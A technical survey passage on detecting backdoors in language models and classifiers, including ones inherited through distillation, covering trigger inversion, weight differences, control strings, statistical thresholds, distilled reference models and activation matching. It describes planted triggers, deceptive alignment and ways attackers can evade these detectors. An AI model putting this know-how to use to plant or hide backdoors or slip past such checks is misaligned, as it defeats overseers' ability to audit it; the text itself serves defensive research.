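*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the target behaviour. It searches for a small change to the input that produces the same output for nearly every input. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early method for image classifiers, looked for a small patch. For each class $c$ it solved

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\bigl(c,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

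where $f$ is the classifier, $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels of the image $x$ it covers. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier answers $c$, and the last term favours small patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. *DISTIL* (2025) replaces the search over pixels with an image generator, which the suspect classifier guides towards possible triggers.

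Text is harder, because a tester can't change a word by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than three quadrillion strings of three tokens. Many ordinary words also push a model towards a particular answer, even though nobody planted them as triggers. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it answer "positive". When they ranked single tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews towards "positive", words like "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while "seriously" ranked 830th.

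Their method adds a penalty for words that work by ordinary means. Let $M_c(z)$ be the average probability of a review's true class minus that of class $c$ when the candidate $z$ follows the review. It is low for a successful candidate. Let $C_c(z)$ measure how closely the change that $z$ makes inside the model points in the direction that leads from reviews of other classes to real examples of class $c$. The method looks for the lowest value of

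$$J_c(z)=M_c(z)+\lambda\,C_c(z).$$

"Effective" moves a negative review in the same direction that real praise would, so the method gives it a large penalty. The trigger, by contrast, produces the answer "positive" without making the review look much like a positive one. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. The method then builds longer strings by adding one token at a time to the 20 best candidates so far.

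On Qwen models with 4 billion parameters that sorted questions into seven topics, the method recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten backdoored models and all 30 in another. The best earlier published method recovered 8 of 30. This method flagged 38 of 40 backdoored models and one of ten clean ones. The search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes (nearly a day) on one A100 graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only two possible answers.

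It also failed to flag any of the ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", since these words receive the same penalty as other praise. A simple list of positive words would have helped, because when the team tried 20 other positive words on those models, the typical word changed the answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously".

Li, Yang and colleagues designed the method for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and call free-form text the hardest case. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) has since applied the method to models that summarise documents, with some success. Across four models and two collections of documents, the method scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on the trigger "Tell me seriously", and 14 to 19 out of 20 on a trigger related to "briefly". The comparison method scored zero on the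 second trigger every time.

Hughes and colleagues had much less success searching with gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. They looked for strings that stop chat models refusing, but none of their three gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger. The searches kept finding strings that would get past almost any model's safety training. A tester should run the same search on a clean reference model and distrust any string that also works on that model.

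### Differences in the weights

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester can compare its weights with the original's. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) describes a way to look for the trigger in the difference between the two sets of weights, without running the suspect model. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to detect a word must change how its early layers respond to that word.

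Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a reference model, and let $x_l[k]$ be the original model's internal representation of token $k$ when it enters layer $l$. Khilar takes a group of $n$ matrices that read the token at that layer, multiplies $x_l[k]$ by the difference $\Delta W_i$ for each one, and averages the lengths of the resulting vectors:

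$$a_l(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \Delta W_i\,x_l[k]\rVert.$$

A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to the token. This number is of little use by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore took several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model, calculated each token's mean score $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among them, and ranked tokens by

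$$z_l(k)=\frac{a_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked word in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Khilar fixed the method before inventing the test triggers. The top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families.

The scores can also be used to flag backdoored models, though the first version wrongly flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight differences unusually small. After Khilar rescaled every difference to the size typical of clean models, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low.

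The evidence comes from small models, the largest with 0.5 billion parameters, and from one artificial task. Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. As published, the method reports only words of at least three letters, so it could not return "tq". Its results still need a behavioural test, because the trigger ranked first even in one damaged model whose backdoor no longer worked.

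This source may be easier to use on the student than on the teacher. The developer knows which model the student started from and can fine-tune a few clean versions of it. The developer may not know the teacher's original model, and if somebody planted the backdoor before the public version appeared, subtracting that version would hide the backdoor.

### Topics and situations

A list of strings is unlikely to cover a trigger such as "the user is asking about a particular company" or "the year is 2028", so testers use groups of prompts as candidates for these triggers. A tester might write 50 questions about each of 40 topics, plus groups that vary the date, the language, or who the user appears to be. The tester then compares how often the target behaviour appears in each group.

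The groups don't need to contain the attacker's exact words. Hughes and colleagues trained models on several ways of referring to Joe Biden. In one model, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. New names also set off the backdoor that Dubiński and colleagues tied to female names. A group about American politicians would have been enough to find the first backdoor, and a group with a dozen women's names would have been enough to find the second.

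A group can also be too broad. If only one prompt in 50 meets the trigger condition and the backdoor fires on 95% of those prompts, the group's firing rate rises by only 1.9 percentage points. It's better to use many narrow groups and to split any that looks slightly unusual. A tester with access to a model's internal activations can use them to decide which groups to examine first.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to automatically recover triggers based on meaning when the target behaviour is known. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then looked for a concept that matched the change. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, which meanings get tested depends mostly on what the tester can think of.

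### Matching the control strings

Each candidate needs control strings that aren't suspected triggers but resemble it in every other way that might affect the model, such as length. Sumit and colleagues used six two-letter controls for "tq", but strings with the same number of letters can have different numbers of tokens. In Qwen and Llama, "tq" is one token, while "qv", "jx" and "zq" are two. In Gemma, "tq" is two tokens, while "vk" and "wz" are one. Of the six controls, only "zx" has the same number of tokens as "tq" in all three models.

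The mismatch could distort selectivity in either direction. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 43% of the time after one-token controls and 60% after two-token controls. For Llama teachers with an appended trigger, the rates were 79% and 62%. A tester can avoid the problem by generating many strings and keeping those with the right token count. If the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the count has to match under both.

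The tester should insert the controls in the same position as the candidate, with the same spaces and punctuation. When Sumit and colleagues appended "tq" to a request that had no final punctuation, they first added a full stop. A control without that full stop would have differed from the "tq" prompt in punctuation as well as in the added string. It also helps to choose the controls before seeing any results.

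The content of the control also matters. If the candidate is "Effective" and the target behaviour is a positive label, another word of praise is a much better control than "zx", because praise makes any model more likely to answer "positive". When the candidate is a group of prompts, the controls are the same questions about a different topic or person.

*Near misses* are strings that differ from the candidate in one small respect. They can follow the pattern of Khilar's training data, which contained the trigger "Quartz ledger:" as well as similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with honest answers. This made it harder for the method to succeed by noticing only that a prefix was unusual.

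| Candidate | Ordinary controls | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "tq" at the end | "zx", "vk" | "TQ", "tp" |
| "Quartz ledger:" at the start | "Harbor manifest:", "Cobalt registry:" | "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" |
| "Effective" after a review | "excellent", "delightful" | "Effectively", "Efficient" |
| Requests that mention a woman's name | The same requests with a man's name | The same requests with "she" and no name |

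Near misses, such as "TQ" for the candidate trigger "tq", show how narrow the backdoor is. The tester should report their firing rates separately and leave them out of the control average. If a model refuses after both strings, counting "TQ" as a control would make the model seem less selective, although the refusal after "TQ" is further evidence of the backdoor.

### Candidates found on the teacher

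Searching only the teacher for triggers and then testing them on the student can miss an inherited backdoor when the teacher's backdoor is broader than the student's. In one of the Llama pairs with an appended trigger, the teacher refused 91% of the time after the control strings, and the student only 8%. A search of that teacher could easily have returned the control string "zx" instead of the trigger "tq". The developer would then have tried "zx" on the student, seen few refusals, and concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor, even though the student refused 98% of the time with "tq".

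A candidate that works on the teacher should be a starting point for a wider search on the student. If it is a two-letter string, the tester can try all 676 two-letter strings. If it is a word or phrase, the tester can try related words, longer versions and parts of it. The tester can put each of these in more than one position in the prompt, because the student may respond only where the trigger appeared in its training prompts. When the two models split text into tokens differently, a token from one may be a meaningless fragment in the other, so the tester should also try the whole words it came from.

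The tester should also search the student for triggers, because its backdoor may come from the training data, in which case the teacher may not respond to the trigger. Trigger inversion usually takes less compute on the student because the model is smaller, and the developer already has the student's training prompts. The tester should pool the candidates from both models and the prompts, and test every candidate on both models. A larger pool covers more possible triggers, but more candidates will stand out by chance, so the tester needs a stricter standard for flagging them.

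## Telling a backdoor from ordinary disagreement

How strict that standard should be depends on how much a student and its teacher differ when neither has a backdoor. This ordinary difference, called the *noise floor*, is a range because it varies with the prompts, the pair of models and how the tester scores their responses.

### How much clean models differ

Even students as large as their teachers can differ from them a great deal. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students of exactly the same design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, these students chose the same label as their teacher for only 77% of new images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Students that started from weights already partway to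 the teacher's agreed with it almost perfectly, which shows that they were capable of matching it, but training from random weights settled on a different solution.

Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from a second, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. High agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore poor evidence that a student copied a particular teacher, since two competent models often give the same answer anyway.

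Language models have more chances to disagree, because they choose a new token at every position. Dou, He and colleagues (2026), in *SRA*, compared a Qwen3 teacher with 8 billion parameters to four smaller Qwen3 models, two of them distilled from it, on 256 school math problems. Given the same text so far, teacher and student preferred different tokens at about 13.8% of positions on average, or about 14 disagreements in a 100-token answer without any trigger. Some of these disagreements affected whether the answer was right, since letting the teacher choose the token at those positions raised the smaller distilled student's accuracy from 48% to 80%.

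Those models all came from one family, and different pretraining can widen the gap. Li and colleagues studied on-policy distillation and measured the share of the student's most probable tokens that were also among the teacher's. That share rose from 72% to 91% when distillation worked and hardly changed when it failed. Distillation tended to fail when the two models reasoned in different styles. A tester therefore can't reuse a noise floor measured on a different pair of models.

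Random sampling adds to these differences. If two models each refuse 2% of requests and a tester sends both the same 120 requests, their measured rates will often differ by one or two percentage points, and occasionally by four. Models also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. The students that Sumit and colleagues trained without triggered prompts gave the exact refusal in at most 2.8% of responses, but they may have learned a few refusals from their backdoored teachers' answers, so this isn't a true noise floor.

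### Three ways to score a response

Checking for one exact refusal misses refusals worded differently, and a longer list of phrases only partly solves this. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a test of 31 common refusal phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Phrase lists can also flag responses that aren't refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins by saying sorry to hear about the user's discomfort, then gives advice.

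A judge model labels responses more accurately than phrase matching. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the judge agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge matched the human label on 96.3% of responses and phrase matching did so on 90.0%, counting only responses on which the human annotators agreed.

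Even a good judge changes the noise floor. Suppose it recognises 95% of refusals but also labels 3% of ordinary answers as refusals. A model that really refuses 2% of the time will then appear to refuse 0.95 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.8%. These errors distort selectivity less, because subtracting the control rate cancels the false refusals. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both kinds of prompt, a true selectivity of 0.50 appears as 0.46.

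With access to the models' probabilities, a tester can compare them directly using the KL divergence. This requires no list of phrases and can pick up changes that haven't yet appeared in the text. Suppose a user asks for a cat's name, and only three first tokens are possible:

| | "Mittens" | "Whiskers" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ordinary request | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Student, ordinary request | 35% | 63% | 2% |
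| Teacher, request with "tq" | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Student, request with "tq" | 3% | 2% | 95% |

For the ordinary request, the divergence of the student from the teacher is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.35}+0.38\ln\frac{0.38}{0.63}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.02}\approx 0.13.$$

With "tq", the difference between the teacher and the student falls to about 0.013. The models differ ten times as much over which name to suggest as over the inherited backdoor. Comparing each model with itself, with and without "tq", gives about 3.7 for the teacher and 3.5 for the student, far above the ordinary disagreement between the two models.

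KL divergence can still miss a weak effect. If a string raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1% to 1% and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the divergence is only 0.014, although a refusal has become ten times as likely. A tester who knows how the refusal begins should track the probability of those words instead. Comparing only the first token also misses a backdoor that changes something later in the answer. Averaging over all positions includes the later change but dilutes it with the many unchanged positions.

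The *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is more sensitive to small shifts than KL divergence. Halving a small difference halves the total variation but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. In tests by Dou and colleagues, a total variation cut-off of 0.1 missed at most 2% of the positions where teacher and student preferred different tokens. KL divergence missed more of them when it selected the same number of positions. Most of these positions are ordinary disagreements, so the extra sensitivity gives someone looking for a backdoor more of them to rule out.

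### Testing 10,000 candidates

Suppose a tester has 10,000 trigger candidates, adds each to 120 prompts, and collects one response per prompt from each model. That makes 2.4 million responses, or nearly seven hours' work at 100 responses a second. Suppose also that harmless strings produce a refusal 2% of the time. The chance that a harmless candidate produces at least $k$ refusals is

$$\Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{120}\binom{120}{i}\,0.02^{i}\,0.98^{120-i}.$$

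| Refusals needed to flag a candidate | Chance for one harmless candidate | Expected false alarms per model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 120 | 3.4% | 341 |
| 10 of 120 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| 12 of 120 | 0.00058% | 0.058 |
| 13 of 120 | 0.000098% | 0.0098 |

Six refusals would be good evidence against a single candidate chosen in advance, but a threshold of six would produce hundreds of false alarms among 10,000 candidates. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the expected number of false alarms, so the tester can keep that chance below 5% by keeping the expected number at or below 0.05. This requires a threshold of 13 refusals. The same threshold works when the tester counts both models, because the expected total number of false alarms is then about 0.02. This method is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests.

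*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni limit to the strongest result, loosens the limit slightly for each result after that, and stops at the first failure. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) applied both methods to 2,496 comparisons of chatbot responses, in 16 groups. Without a correction, 1,798 comparisons were statistically significant; 1,400 remained significant with Holm's method and 1,347 with Bonferroni. In a trigger search, where at most a few candidates are real triggers, the two methods' thresholds would be almost identical.

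Most of the backdoors described so far would still easily reach thirteen refusals. A trigger that works 20% of the time would reach that number in more than 99% of tests, while one that works 10% of the time would reach it in about 42%.

The calculation depends heavily on the 2% background rate. With the imperfect judge described above, the apparent background rate is 4.8% and the threshold rises to 20. Odd strings may also cause more refusals than ordinary text. A harmless string that makes a model refuse 10% of the time has the same 42% chance of a false alarm. Nearly all the candidates should be harmless, so the tester can use them to check the 2% rate. If far more than 341 produce six or more refusals in one model, 2% is too low, or the model has a broad backdoor that responds to many strings.

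A two-stage screen is much cheaper:

1. Test every candidate on 20 prompts with both models, which takes 400,000 responses. Keep those that cause at least three refusals in either model. About 0.7% of harmless candidates will pass in each model, leaving roughly 140.
2. Test the survivors on 120 new prompts, which takes another 34,000 responses. Since there are now only about 280 tests, the threshold falls to 10 refusals.

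The total is about 434,000 responses, less than a fifth of the original number. Adding six control strings for every candidate that passes the first stage brings it to about 637,000. The second stage needs new prompts because some candidates will have passed the first set by chance. The main drawback is a greater chance of missing weak triggers. A trigger that works half the time will almost always pass the first stage, but one that works 20% of the time will fail it in about a fifth of tests, if only one of the models responds to it.

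### Counting prompts rather than responses

These calculations assume one response per prompt. With eight per prompt, treating the responses as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. For a model that refuses 10% of the time, treating 960 responses to 120 prompts as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about one percentage point. If the model treats each prompt the same way all eight times, the true figure is 2.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar gap in real results from a reading test where many questions shared a passage. The correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

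Resampling whole prompts, as Sumit and colleagues did, avoids the problem. The tester draws 120 prompts at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, and keeps every version of each drawn prompt along with both models' responses. The tester then recalculates each model's selectivity and the change between them, and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each quantity. This works well for a few final candidates but not for screening 10,000, because 2,000 repeats are too few to estimate a probability as small as one in 200,000.

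New prompts are therefore usually a better use of computing time than more responses to old ones. In a worked example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance of the average score, while a second answer to every question reduces it by a third, and no number of extra answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

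Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. In a trigger search, this could hide the backdoor entirely. If the trigger raises the chance that a response opens with a refusal from 1% to 40%, but the chance of an ordinary opening is still 60%, a model that always picks its most likely token will never refuse.

### Triggers that also work on clean models

A candidate can pass all these tests without being a planted trigger. Wang and Zhao recreated an image trigger that Ge and colleagues had published in 2021 and tried it on clean models. On CIFAR-10, it made a clean teacher choose the attacker's label for 94% of images, and clean students distilled from that teacher did so for 85% to 97%. On larger images from ImageNet, the equivalent trigger worked on clean models only about 1% of the time. Another published kind of trigger raised the share of images that a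 clean CIFAR-10 model put in the attacker's class by 14 to 90 percentage points, depending on the pattern's strength.

If a tester tried the first pattern on a suspect CIFAR-10 teacher and student, both models would respond, and random patterns might well have no such effect. By the usual standard, the student would appear to have inherited a backdoor. Only testing a clean teacher and student, which respond in the same way, would reveal the mistake.

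The clean pair should resemble the suspect pair as closely as possible in size, pretraining, distillation prompts and training settings. The tester runs the same candidates and controls on both pairs and scores them the same way. The clean pair's scores give a noise floor for the differences between teacher and student. It is often impossible to match the suspect teacher closely, because a developer who downloaded it may not know how its maker trained it. One clean pair also can't show how much results vary between training runs.

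### Setting a threshold from many models

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) dealt with that variation by training a pool of reference models. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and orders an image classifier from a company that trains models. The authority chooses the training data and settings, so it can train its own versions for comparison. The backdoors are *semantic*, meaning that a natural kind of image triggers them and there is no fixed pattern to search for. In one example, the classifier labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

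The authority trains 14 clean models with different random choices and 14 with backdoors of its own. To compare two models, it shows both the same images and measures how much their logits differ. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{median}\{\,d(\theta,\theta_i):\theta_i\in M,\ \theta_i\neq\theta\,\},$$

where $\theta$ is the suspect, $M$ is the set of clean models and $d$ is the distance between two models. A score above the threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor. The authority picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models, by maximising *Youden's J*, which is the share of backdoored models it catches plus the share of clean models it passes, minus one. Guessing gives 0 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

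Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models in turn, using the other 27 to set the threshold. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 for standard models on both main datasets, which means 26 of 28 were classified correctly. For models trained to resist small changes to their inputs, J was 1.00 in three pools and 0.86 in a fourth. Existing backdoor detectors reached at most 0.64 on the same six pools. On a face recognition task, J was only 0.50. When the test included models trained to resemble clean ones, J fell to 0.48 with ordinary test images and 0.72 with images generated from the suspect model, even with 180 reference models.

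The best figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose its distance measure after comparing many options on some of the same models. With only 28 models, even a perfect score is compatible with a true Youden's J of 0.80. J also treats a false alarm and a missed backdoor as equally serious, which may not suit a tester who expects most models to be clean. If a method catches 93% of backdoored models and passes 93% of clean ones, and 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, it will flag about nine of them along with 69 clean models. The authority could choose a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more backdoors. Berta and colleagues add that a company could trigger a false alarm merely by cutting training short.

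The developer in the opening case could use a similar pool for the student, since it is small and they know its training settings. They would distil several clean students, measure each one's selectivity for a flagged candidate, and see whether the suspect student stands out. If the suspect is no different from 14 clean students, it still has a 1 in 15 chance of scoring highest, so the developer needs at least 19 clean students to bring that chance down to 5%. Testing thousands of candidates this way would take far too many models, so the developer should test only the few that survive the earlier screening. Berta and colleagues estimate that their own method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though an authority can reuse the threshold as long as the test remains secret.

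## Training a student that should not inherit the backdoor

The clean students described so far need a clean teacher, which a developer may not have if the only available teacher is suspect. But the developer can train a new student only on the suspect teacher's responses to clean inputs. If this student learns the teacher's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor, it can serve as a clean reference for the teacher.

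Here the developer tries to train a student without the backdoor. If this succeeds, the teacher and student will disagree when the trigger appears, which makes the raw gap between them useful again.

The approach rests on two premises:

1. Clean inputs carry no trace of the backdoor, so a student trained only on them doesn't learn it.
2. The student generalises well, so it behaves like the teacher on ordinary inputs it never saw in training.

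It is hard to train a student that matches its teacher on unseen ordinary inputs but does not inherit the backdoor. Hinton's student learned to recognise handwritten 3s without training on any. A student that generalises this well would make an excellent reference, but it might also learn the backdoor without training on the trigger.

### Finding poisoned training data

*Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) uses such a student to look for tampered images in a classifier's training data. The method needs the suspect classifier, its training data and some clean images, which can be unlabelled.

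1. Run the suspect classifier on the clean images.
2. Train a new classifier to reproduce its outputs.
3. Run both classifiers on the original training data.
4. Treat the images that they classify differently as possible poison.

Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. A student distilled from it on clean images, none of which has a sticker, learns only what stop signs look like. Given a stop sign with the sticker, the original classifier outputs "speed limit" and the student outputs "stop". Yoshida and Fujino reported in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (2020) that, in image experiments, the distilled model performed as well as a model that had never had a backdoor.

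The second premise determines how useful the list of disagreements is. If 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and the classifiers disagree on 95% of those and 5% of the rest, the list will contain 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. The user could shorten it by looking at the suspect classifier's answers. Ordinary mistakes should be spread over many classes, while the suspect often puts all of an attacker's images in one.

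Similarly, the developer in the opening case could train a new student on the teacher's answers to prompts that no attacker could have influenced, such as questions written by their own staff, and then test it on the original 3,000 distillation prompts. If 150 of them end in "tq", the teacher refuses those and the new student should answer them. The developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, but this comparison can find it only if it appears in the original prompts.

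*BeDKD* (2025) treats agreement between two models, rather than disagreement, as the sign of a poisoned example. It first trains a copy of the suspect model on a few clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, which destroys the copy's ordinary behaviour but is meant to leave the backdoor in place. The copy and the suspect should then disagree on clean examples and agree on poisoned ones.

### Do clean inputs carry a trace?

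A set of clean prompts is unlikely to contain a rare trigger by accident. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not including it. It is harder to tell whether the teacher's responses to prompts without the trigger are enough to pass on the backdoor.

Several results suggest that students usually don't inherit a backdoor when their training data doesn't contain the trigger. The backdoor did not transfer when Sumit and colleagues left the trigger out of the distillation prompts, or when Hong's team distilled classifiers on clean images. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes a related test with fifteen combinations of trigger and backdoor. One team planted the backdoors, and another tried to remove them without training on the triggers. Training on a different model's outputs suppressed the bad behaviour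 but also damaged the model's abilities. A little further training on the original backdoored model's outputs often restored the abilities without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. The researchers did not test whether this would work if the first team had prepared for it.

Other results are less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (2024) reports tests on image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other models to use. Distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%. Some of the remaining 27.51% may be ordinary misclassification, but probably not all of it. Among language models, Mansurov's logit-distilled students refused up to 46% of requests containing a rare trigger, and more when the trigger was made of common words.

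A student can inherit part of the backdoor and still be a useful reference. If the teacher refuses 98% of triggered requests and the student refuses 46%, the gap is still 52 percentage points. The comparison becomes unreliable when the student inherits most of the backdoor or when the teacher's backdoor fires only occasionally.

### Does the student copy everything else?

The second premise looks weaker. Stanton's image classifiers often disagreed with their teacher even though they shared its design. The distilled image encoders also lost 6.35% in accuracy. Any ordinary difference like these could be mistaken for a sign of a backdoor.

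Gaps in the training prompts add more differences between student and teacher that are unrelated to a backdoor. If the clean prompts include no questions about contract law, the student may give a muddled answer where the teacher gives a good one. In a raw comparison, this difference looks the same as one caused by a backdoor triggered by contract law.

If the suspected trigger is a string such as "tq", control strings mostly solve the problem. A student that knows nothing about contracts will do badly whether the question ends in "tq" or "zx", so its ignorance shouldn't produce a difference between the two. But if the suspected trigger is contract law itself, adding questions about it to the training prompts would teach the student the missing material and, if contract law really is the trigger, the backdoor as well.

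### What the theory guarantees

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which a distilled copy is certain or nearly certain to expose a trigger. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, played with functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an ordinary function $f$ from a known class of functions $\mathcal F$.
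2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*),\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

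The defender judges one input at a time and never has to search for the trigger. This is closer to checking each request as it reaches a chatbot than to auditing a model before release.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

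The defender trains a new function on random inputs labelled by the function they received, then uses the new function to predict the label of the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with fresh random inputs and take a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the received function's output, the defender declares the input a trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of its work, calls this "distillation plus ensembling".

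A vote can go wrong in two ways, which correspond to the two premises. First, the training inputs may include one on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, the chance of this is at most one in five, so the other votes should outweigh the ones that go wrong this way. Second, the new function may predict badly. With $m-1$ training inputs, the best general method has an error rate of at most $d/m$, where $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class. This measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers.

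More training inputs make the second error rarer but the first more likely. With $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$ and enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is roughly at most

$$\frac{3d}{m}<15\,d\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, with $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, each new function trains on about 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

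Applied literally, the formula sets impractical requirements for language models. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a student with half a billion parameters, lowering the bound to 1% would require a backdoor that affects fewer than about one input in 750 billion, and about 150 billion training inputs per vote. But such bounds are known to be very loose for neural networks, which learn from far less data than the bounds imply. The theorem explains why a distilled copy can work, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many prompts to use.

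The general learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. Some classes, called *efficiently PAC learnable*, have a method that needs only polynomial time to find a function that is probably correct on nearly all inputs. Using that method in the same voting procedure gives a fast defence, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

The reverse isn't true, because some defences need no learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests applied before the tree gives its output, which takes no longer than running the tree once. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of an unusually long series of tests, either in the tree received or in the original.

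Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change the answer of a general circuit, a class of model about as expressive as neural networks, on one input and hide the change so well that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. Distillation fails here because the circuit's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so a student can't learn them or predict what the right answer to the trigger would have been. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but the result rules out an efficient defence that works on every possible model.

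Real attackers might also choose a trigger that affects clean models, as the image pattern that Wang and Zhao recreated did on CIFAR-10. The distilled copy could then respond just as the teacher does. ARC's own interest is in *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to behave well during training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. This behaviour comes from ordinary training rather than an attacker, so training a new model might produce it again. ARC therefore doubts that distillation would be a reliable defence.

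### Matching activations instead of outputs

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a reference model to imitate the suspect's internal activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) rather than its written output. The method compares these activations, so it requires the suspect's weights and would not work through a paid interface.

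The team starts with a public model that it believes to be clean, usually from the same family as the suspect. Both models read about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and training adjusts the reference until its activations match the suspect's. Neither model writes a response. For a new prompt $x$, the distance score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\bigl\lVert r_l(x)-h_l(x)\bigr\rVert_2,$$

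where $h_l(x)$ is the suspect's list of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt, and $r_l(x)$ is the reference's. The score should be small for ordinary prompts and large where the suspect does something that the reference never learned. A second version, the cosine score, compares only the directions of the two lists and often separated the backdoors more clearly.

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a shared theme and measured how many standard deviations each group lay above the ordinary level (its *z-score*). One suspect model replied with a quotation from Voldemort when the user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned the books did not set off this backdoor, but their cosine z-score was 6.06. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise reached 2.74. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 harmless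 groups would score at least 2.74 by chance, so only the score of 6.06 is striking by itself.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the team's informal account, offers an explanation. A model with a precise trigger has to recognise inputs that almost match it to avoid responding to them. Recognising these inputs affects the model's activations even when its answer is normal, and the reference model never learned to do this. By comparing activations, a tester may therefore be able to tell that they are close to a trigger before they find it, which comparing firing rates would not reveal.

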